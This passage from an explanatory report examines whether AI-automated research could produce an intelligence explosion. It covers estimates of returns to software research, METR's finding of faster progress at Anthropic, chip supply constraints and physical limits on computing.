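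Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's prediction error, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together in one large model. This difference matters because improvements can overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found. A thousand AI researchers could each find a 1% improvement, but the lab might get only a small part of the total by combining them.

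### What labs spend on experiments

Labs already use much of their computing power for research. Final training runs take a small share of computing power at OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, including training, and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research and development took about 60% of the two combined.

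Experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI researchers could recover some of this lost time without new hardware. If chips in experiments did half as much useful work as chips in final runs, closing the gap completely would double the number of experiments, but a lab could do this only once.

No leading lab has had to work with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. The record of software progress therefore comes from labs that could run more and larger experiments every year.

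Forecasters can use surveys to ask researchers to imagine other conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mostly on surveys to estimate the effect of AI researchers as good as the best human, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as a lab's human staff. They concluded that algorithms would improve 25 times as fast, though this speedup takes at least 900 times as much labor.

People may find it easier to imagine less computing power, since many have worked with smaller budgets. The survey answers behind AI 2027 imply that a lab with a tenth of its computing power would progress about 2.7 times more slowly. In the production function with equal weights, it would progress 3.2 times more slowly at σ = 1 and 5.5 times more slowly at σ = 0.5. The answers therefore fit easy substitution better, though such guesses could easily be wrong by as much as these figures differ.

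The more than 500 AI researchers surveyed in *Resource Democratization* were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than of computing power. The lab researchers Forethought interviewed mostly expected experiments to be the main constraint, but they were imagining a lab with abundant AI labor, where talent would no longer be scarce. In such a lab, losing nine-tenths of the chips would also mean losing most of the researchers, so answers based on a human staff probably understate the slowdown.

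## Whether progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Once AI does the research, every gain in efficiency also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each one usually takes more work than the last. Progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

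### The condition for acceleration

Most models of this process start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the lab's algorithms, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures duplicated work, as in the section on copying. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same amount to efficiency every year, so their yearly percentage gain halves each time efficiency doubles.

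On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, known as the returns to software research, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

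Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1. Each new doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers work on it.

| Doubling | Researchers | Effort needed at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 0.8 | Effort needed at r = 1.5 | Months at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
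| Second | 2 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 4 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

At r = 0.8, the work grows faster than the workforce. Efficiency would keep rising, but the tenth doubling would take more than two years. At r = 1.5, the tenth doubling would take about three weeks, and all later doublings, no matter how many, would happen within two and a half years of the start. This is the explosion to infinity that some economists have in mind, though a real lab would reach the limits of efficiency first.

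Duplicated work makes doubling times change more gradually. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.5, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, instead of 21% less.

### Estimating r from past progress

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson estimate r this way in their report for Forethought. In their basic case, AI replaces every researcher at a lab while the lab's hardware stays the same. They ask whether the feedback from better algorithms is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

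They assumed that the efficiency of language models doubles every six months, a compromise between two estimates. One, about eight months for training, left out improvements made after the main stage of training. The other, about four months for the cost of running models, included the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Estimates for other fields varied widely, with training efficiency doubling about every 16 months in image recognition and every four months in Go.

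If the research staff at leading labs grows about 2.4-fold a year, a figure from later studies, then r is 1.6 if efficiency doubles every six months, 1.2 if it doubles every eight months, and 2.4 if it doubles every four months. Eth and Davidson concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, so an explosion was plausible.

This method attributes all the progress to added staff, but labs were also adding chips, so an r based only on headcount is probably too high. To correct for computing power, Ho and Whitfill divide their estimate for language models by three, which lowers it from 1.89 to 0.63.

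### Long training runs

Even if r is above 1, the lab can't use many improvements until it trains a new model, which may take months. In the example with r = 1.5, suppose that each doubling also needed a three-month training run that could not overlap with the research. The first three doublings would take 9.0, 7.8 and 6.8 months, and later ones would approach three months. Efficiency would eventually grow about 16-fold a year, far faster than today, but that rate would stop rising.

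Eth and Davidson consider training time one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the need for experiments. They think labs could get around the training obstacle by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. If algorithms become four times as efficient, for example, a lab with 90-day runs could train a model with twice the effective compute in 45 days. After another fourfold gain, the next run could take about 22 days. Half of the doublings in efficiency would then go into faster training instead of better models.

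In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go around the feedback loop once the "generation time." Capabilities can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Halving the generation time with each loop is fast enough, because 90 + 45 + 22.5 days and so on never exceeds 180 days. If generations instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, so capabilities don't reach infinity in finite time.

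It also can't happen if generations have any minimum length, and Ord thinks they probably do. But growth can still be faster than exponential, because a lab with more AI researchers can put more improvements into each run. If three successive three-month runs made a model 2, 4 and 16 times better on some scale, it would be 128 times better after nine months.

A long training run therefore limits how fast an intelligence explosion can be, but it doesn't have to prevent one, because some improvements don't need a full run. A lab can give a finished model further training, improve the tools around it, or reduce the computing power it needs to run. These improvements might run out sooner than those from new training runs, and a lab would eventually need new models to keep making progress.

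### How much progress could fit into a year

Knowing whether progress accelerates doesn't reveal how much of it there will be. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after a lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That gives it 900 times as much labor, while its computing power stays fixed. They drew the inputs at random from ranges based partly on surveys and partly on their own judgment:

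- The new workforce at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of eight.
- The value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Efficiency can rise by a factor of between a million and 10 million billion before it reaches its limits.

They found about a 60% chance that the lab would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress here means the progress made in a year at the recent rate, counting both better software and more chips. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase.

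The 60% is not the probability that progress keeps accelerating, because a lab could pass the three-year mark even at r = 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has contributed half of recent progress. If software advanced at a constant eight times its recent rate for a year, the lab would make eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of total progress. With the median inputs, the initial jump in labor matters more than the feedback loop.

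They also put the chance that progress accelerates after this first jump at about 60%, but that figure follows from the range they chose for r. They gave equal weight to equal proportional changes between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. The simulation works out what these assumptions imply, but it adds no evidence about r.

The model's first input is also weak. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five researchers guessed how much the AI workforce would speed up overall progress, with answers ranging from 2 to 20 times. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental compute at 1, so a shortage of experiments never caps the rate of progress. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They put more weight on the broader conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times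 as fast, and possibly ten times, but not 30 times without a completely new approach to AI.

### Wider ability and greater efficiency

The models so far assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI, illustrates the problem with this assumption. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

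Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

If efficiency improved but AI could not do more of the tasks, research would be limited by the people doing the remaining tasks at human speed. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research output to at most about six times what people would achieve alone, however many copies the lab runs. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

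If capability improved but not efficiency, the lab would have to spread the same chips over more tasks. Suppose its chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers. Full automation would let those chips do any task, but their total output would still be that of 1,000 researchers. To get more output from the same chips, the lab would need more efficient algorithms.

Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates into a growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year. The main estimate measures how much less computing power models need to reach a fixed score on difficult science questions. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07, barely enough for acceleration.

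Nobody has measured what share of research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimated it from METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to software and assumed that with each doubling of the time horizon, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still requires people. If people had to do half of the research, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. Tadepalli's estimates give an r of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

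The 60% figure is based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. Real research may include more very long tasks, such as finding a promising new direction, which would slow automation. At the low end of the range Tadepalli considers, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work.

To allow for this uncertainty, he drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability was too slow in 7%, and both were too slow in the remaining 7%.

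Tadepalli says the 49% is the share of draws that end in an explosion when the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, not the probability of an explosion. Slightly different ranges would change the share because the central estimate of efficiency is so close to the threshold. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

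The model also leaves out training and experimental compute, so it does not allow for long training runs or a shortage of experiments stopping an explosion. Even if 49% were a sound probability within the model, the chance in a real lab could be lower.

### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. They asked how much a better model would have to help research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three links:

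return to research × gain in research effort from better models × gain in models from better algorithms > 1

The first link is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, much like r. They took both to be tripling each year, so this link equals 1. They measured models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1% increase in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, which makes the third link 6.5 in the units they use. The middle link must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would have to make research at least 15% or so more productive.

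Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic's research would have to become 15% more productive when the company switched from one to the other. To check whether AI was helping that much, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point.

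At 15% per point, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It describes engineers' tasks, which are only part of what research needs.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. There is no data to test this, but the economists think each point is becoming more valuable, and they do not rule out that progress will soon accelerate by itself.

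### Two sceptical arguments

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and technology writer Naam (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that labs need exponentially more resources to maintain the present pace of progress, and that they may need better AI just to keep it from slowing. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology.

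Naam's calculation draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. With their own figures of 9% and 15%, the loop is too weak by a factor of only 1.7. If Naam kept their other inputs, he must have assumed that each point on the index adds 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Over 16 points, AI would then have made research only 27% to 60% more productive. That may be closer to the truth than the engineers' fourfold estimate, since people often overrate how much a tool helps them.

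One reply to Naam is that the loop's strength changes over time, so a loop that was on average five times too weak over the past two years could be much closer to the threshold now. Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but less than six weeks later METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may do the same. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, says the argument rests on many assumptions and calls himself agnostic.

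Some philosophers doubt that even rapid growth in computing power would produce an intelligence explosion, because each increase seems to bring a smaller benefit. By the economists' figures, ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whether a lab starts with a thousand chips or a million. Effective compute must therefore grow exponentially for the score to rise at a steady rate. Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips in this calculation, so an explosion in efficiency might produce only steady progress in intelligence.

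How serious this is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord gives the example of Elo scores, which rate chess players. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, but each gain of 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. Nobody knows which scale, if either, is right for intelligence.

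The condition derived by Cunningham and colleagues avoids the problem because it depends on how much each point helps research. If every point made research 15% more productive, a steady rise in the score would make research effort grow exponentially. A lab could also use better algorithms to run more copies of a model that was no smarter than before. The objection would be strong if further points added less and less to research and the additional copies mostly duplicated one another's work. So far, newer models seem to help research more per point, but this may not continue once models are far better than people.

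### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its estimate of a roughly twofold speedup on work its staff did at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

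Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely fitted to the tests than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had contributed in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by about two-thirds.

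But Anthropic kept adding chips during this time. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the only cause METR ruled out was faster growth in training compute. That doesn't show how much of the progress came from the number of chips growing at its usual rate.

Suppose chips and software each contributed half of the lab's old pace of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the contribution from chips has not changed. For the overall pace to double, software progress must have tripled. If the lab had then stopped adding chips, its pace would have fallen to one and a half times the old rate, even with software progress unchanged. Software progress would probably have slowed too, because the lab could no longer have increased the number of experiments and AI copies it ran.

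A lab can also speed up once without continuing to accelerate. If it adopts a useful tool, it may work twice as fast from then on without any feedback loop. To find out whether r is above 1, METR would have to check whether the pace keeps rising after the lab stops adding staff and chips, or at least correct for those additions.

METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. This is some evidence against the view that useful ideas are already running out. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic said it removed the material because publishing it could help other AI developers go faster.

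In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The judgment about the threshold concerns how much AI helps with research, and an AI could help a great deal while r was still below 1.

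### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different evidence. The table shows published values of r, most of them collected by Tadepalli, and includes a 2024 study of computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | mainly computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
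| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, before their correction | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, before their correction | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All but one of these ranges either span 1 or start at 1, and the exception falls below 1 after Ho and Whitfill's correction for computing power. Chess programming also differs from language model research, which is newer and whose staff has grown much faster. People have worked on chess programs for decades, so the easiest improvements may be gone.

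The largest disagreement is about how fast algorithms for language models are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The next table shows what each rate would mean for r if research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, and for the economists' 15% threshold if their other inputs stay the same.

| Gain in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
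|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | main stage of training, small models | 0.5 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | main stage of training, largest models | 1.1 | 18% |
| 3-fold | main stage of training, 2012 to 2023 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of training, 2025 estimate | 1.5 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages of training, 2026 estimate | 2.7 | 7% |

At tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7%, so the economists' own estimate of 9% would be enough for acceleration. At 1.5-fold a year, even 40% would not be enough. Changing this one input can therefore reverse the conclusion under the same theory.

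This rate is hard to measure because leading labs no longer publish how much computing power they use for training. Researchers have to estimate it, and if a new model used twice as much as they assume, they will overestimate the improvement from its algorithms by a factor of two. Estimates that cover all stages of training also include gains from better data and from further training on tasks. Labs achieved some of those gains by using money and computing power.

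The studies also differ in whether they measure the efficiency of training models or of running them. To run more AI researchers on the same chips, a lab needs each copy to use less compute, but most of the data are about training. Tadepalli uses the cost of running models where he can, but his main estimate covers a small number of open models over a short period. Eth and Davidson assume that the two kinds of efficiency improve at about the same rate.

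Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide to a lab with fixed chips, because some algorithms work better at larger scales. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found such algorithms because they were building ever larger machines. With a fixed stock, AI researchers would look for algorithms that suit the chips they had, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

Better data on efficiency would help more than another model of the feedback loop. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues have asked labs to publish the training compute of their models since 2024, which would let researchers calculate the rate directly.

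## How fast hardware can grow, and its physical limits

Assuming a fixed number of chips shows what software could do alone, but leading labs are all still buying chips. AI could also help design and build chips, which would add two feedback loops to self-improvement, both slower than the software loop.

### Better chips and more chips

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe these loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). Existing factories then produce better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories. This produces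 more chips, which can run more AI to direct the next round of building.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip research second and chip production last. Chip researchers often pass on specialized knowledge in person, so there is less written material to train a model on, and their experiments need physical equipment. Automating chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

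| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a new model, about three months | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | changing the factories and printing new chips, many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | building new factories, years | 80% | 90% |

Forethought calls these percentages very rough. They assume that AI has fully automated the work and that regulation or conflict doesn't slow it down.

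The figure for chip technology is based on the historical record, in which each doubling of research inputs in computer hardware produced about five doublings in operations per dollar. On the scale used for software, that is an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought expects a lower value for AI researchers, because past inputs included equipment as well as thinking, and because returns should fall as chips approach physical limits.

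The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything that chip production needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. That alone gives an r of 1, so any improvement in the robots' design raises r above the threshold. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

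Progress could therefore accelerate later even if the software loop is too weak. In one of Forethought's scenarios, progress from all three loops combined starts at about the 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up. In another, software improvements raise effective compute about a thousandfold, then slow until the hardware loops take over.

### How long the delays are

A new chip design can reach customers fairly quickly, because a factory can often start printing it without new machines. But Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic circuits about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and package them with memory about 8 weeks before it ships.

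A new manufacturing process takes much longer. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing one, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. AI researchers could shorten development, but faster thinking would do less to speed up construction and the installation of machines.

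The gains from each new process are also modest. TSMC plans to start volume production of its A14 process in 2028. A14 chips will be 10% to 15% faster than chips made with its current most advanced process at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. AI chips have improved faster because their designers also found better ways to use the transistors, such as doing arithmetic with less precise numbers.

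A new chip factory takes more than a year to start producing chips, so a software intelligence explosion that lasted a year would run on chips that already existed or that existing factories could deliver in that time.

Chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A large data center usually takes a year or more to build, and a grid connection can take several years if the site needs new power lines or power stations. Some developers avoid part of the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but the turbines also have to be manufactured.

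No law of nature requires these delays. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brain tissue, in days. If machines could do the same with chips, effective compute might double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as it has recently. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs the way a chip can, and it grows from materials that other organisms have already made. The example shows that physics allows fast replication, but it is little help in estimating how soon robots could replace a chip factory.

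### How fast the supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include its Rubin chips.

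These figures describe new chips, but a lab runs its AI researchers on all its chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and chips stay in use, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

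Computing power grows through both more chips and better ones. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful.

Besides memory, which has been scarce throughout 2026, the main constraints are packaging and logic wafers. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories print the processors. Packaging joins the processors to their fast memory, and most AI chips depend on a TSMC method called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Packaging and memory were therefore the bottlenecks that year, while phones and other computers used most of the advanced logic.

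TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. But Wang (2026) reported in July that capacity still fell short of demand (*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, the shortage also covered TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes, according to Chen (2026) (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

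A shortage of logic wafers would be harder to fix than a shortage of packaging, because it would require building new factories. An industry that uses 12% of a supply can grow about eightfold by outbidding other buyers. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take a little over two years, or longer if each wafer yields more computing power. After that, the number of chips could grow only as fast as factory capacity.

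TSMC is trying to speed this up by converting older production lines, building 13 factories in Taiwan and adding $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona. It raised its capital budget from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026. Most of the new factories will not affect supply for several years, so their output depends on decisions people are making now, before AI can automate much of the industry.

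### A little automation outside software

Even a small amount of automation outside software could change whether progress accelerates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Chip designers and software researchers, for example, benefit from each other's advances. Research also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth keeps speeding up if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

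In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity, meaning growth to infinity, within six years.

A rough calculation shows why 5% could matter, since better software and better chips both add to the growth of effective compute. If AI does a share s of chip research, a simplified condition for acceleration is:

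r for software + s × r for chips > 1

Suppose r for software is 0.8, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. If r for chips is 5, automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25. The total is 1.05, just enough for acceleration.

This simplified calculation leaves out delays. In practice, the extra 0.25 would take years to have its full effect. The calculation also assumes that more work on the automated tasks can make up for less work on the others. If it can't, doing 5% of the tasks instantly would make research only about 5% faster. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The outcome then depends on how soon the automated share of tasks rises from 5% to 20% or 50%, and chip research is harder to automate than software research.

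### Waiting for enough computing power

Hardware can also delay an AI system that software researchers already know how to build. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a quantity called headroom, which is the computing capacity available when software reaches human-level AI, divided by the capacity that such an AI needs. If superintelligence needs Q times as much as human-level AI, headroom is F and capacity grows at a continuous rate g, then:

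years until there is enough capacity = ln(Q / F) / g

Burtsev sets Q at 100 and g at 0.25 a year, or about 28% annual growth. With no spare capacity, F is 1 and the wait is ln(100) / 0.25, or 18.4 years. Burtsev uses these values of Q and g as illustrations, not as estimates of what superintelligence would need. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports for chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, g is 0.92 and the wait falls to five years.

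| Headroom when human-level AI arrives | Wait at 28% growth a year | Wait at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no spare capacity) | 18.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 15.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 8 | 10.1 years | 2.8 years |

The last row is a moderate hardware overhang. A headroom of 100 would remove the wait entirely.

The wait for hardware delays superintelligence only if it is longer than the time software needs to get there. In the scenario Burtsev uses for this calculation, software alone would take almost 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A five-year wait for hardware would make no difference, but an 18-year wait would add more than six years. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software takes less than six months, so hardware would be the limit in every row of the table.

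Better algorithms would shorten the wait by reducing Q. If they cut the requirement to a third each year while capacity grew 2.5-fold, a 100-fold gap would close in 2.3 years. But Q could be much larger than 100, and a 10,000-fold gap would take twice as long to close.

Capacity is also unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year for five years, mainly because of electricity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Each watt therefore did about a third more computing every year. At that rate, 2.5-fold growth in computing needs almost 1.9 times as much electricity each year, or about 23 times as much after five years. If AI uses 30 gigawatts now, it would then need about 700, roughly a fifth of the electricity the world generates today. If the power supply for AI grew only 30% a year, computing power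 would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and the same total increase would take more than eight years.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics sets limits on how much computing a given amount of energy can support. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

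Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because it turns two numbers into one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, so the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so chips could become about three million times as efficient before reaching the limit.

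The gap is larger for a whole data center. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI's figures for the New Carlisle site work out to about 7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Even if each operation erases twice as many bits as assumed, the limit is about 25 million times higher.

Current technology probably can't get close to the Landauer limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the present approach to chipmaking has room for about a 200-fold improvement. If each new manufacturing process cut power use by 25% to 30%, as TSMC expects from A14, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 new processes. Better chip designs could achieve that gain sooner.

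The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo each step, so it doesn't have to erase bits as it computes and could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built one that could compete with ordinary chips.

### Signals that cannot outrun light

A machine with more chips is usually larger, so its signals travel farther. Light covers about 10 centimeters in one tick of a 3-gigahertz clock, and it is a third slower in optical fiber. A signal through fiber takes about 5 microseconds to cross a data center one kilometer wide and about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth.

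The travel time of light between chips matters most for work that has to happen in order. Suppose the chips that run the hypothetical 100-layer model exchange results twice in every layer, so each token involves 200 exchanges. If the chips are three meters apart, the travel time adds about 3 microseconds per token, far less than the 1.4 milliseconds they need to read the weights. At a kilometer apart it adds a millisecond, and at 1,000 kilometers it adds a second, so the model can write at most one token a second.

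Operators can avoid long signal delays by keeping each running model on chips close together. Copies on different continents can still work on separate problems and exchange occasional messages. The speed of light therefore limits how fast a single stream of thought can run on a large machine, but it hardly affects how many can run at once.

Training is harder to spread out because the usual method combines gradients from the whole machine after every step. If each step waited for one signal from the other side of the Earth, a run of a million steps would take about 28 hours longer. On a machine spread around the sun at the distance of the Earth's orbit, a signal would take almost 17 minutes to cross, and the same run would take more than 30 years longer. To avoid this delay, the lab would have to train separate models in different places or combine their results less often.

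### How much room is left

Forethought measures the distance to the physical limits in orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | In plain numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 to 13 orders | 1 to 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | 6 orders | 1 million times |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 5 orders | 100,000 times |
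| Chip production, with all the energy of the sun | 9 more orders | 1 billion times more |

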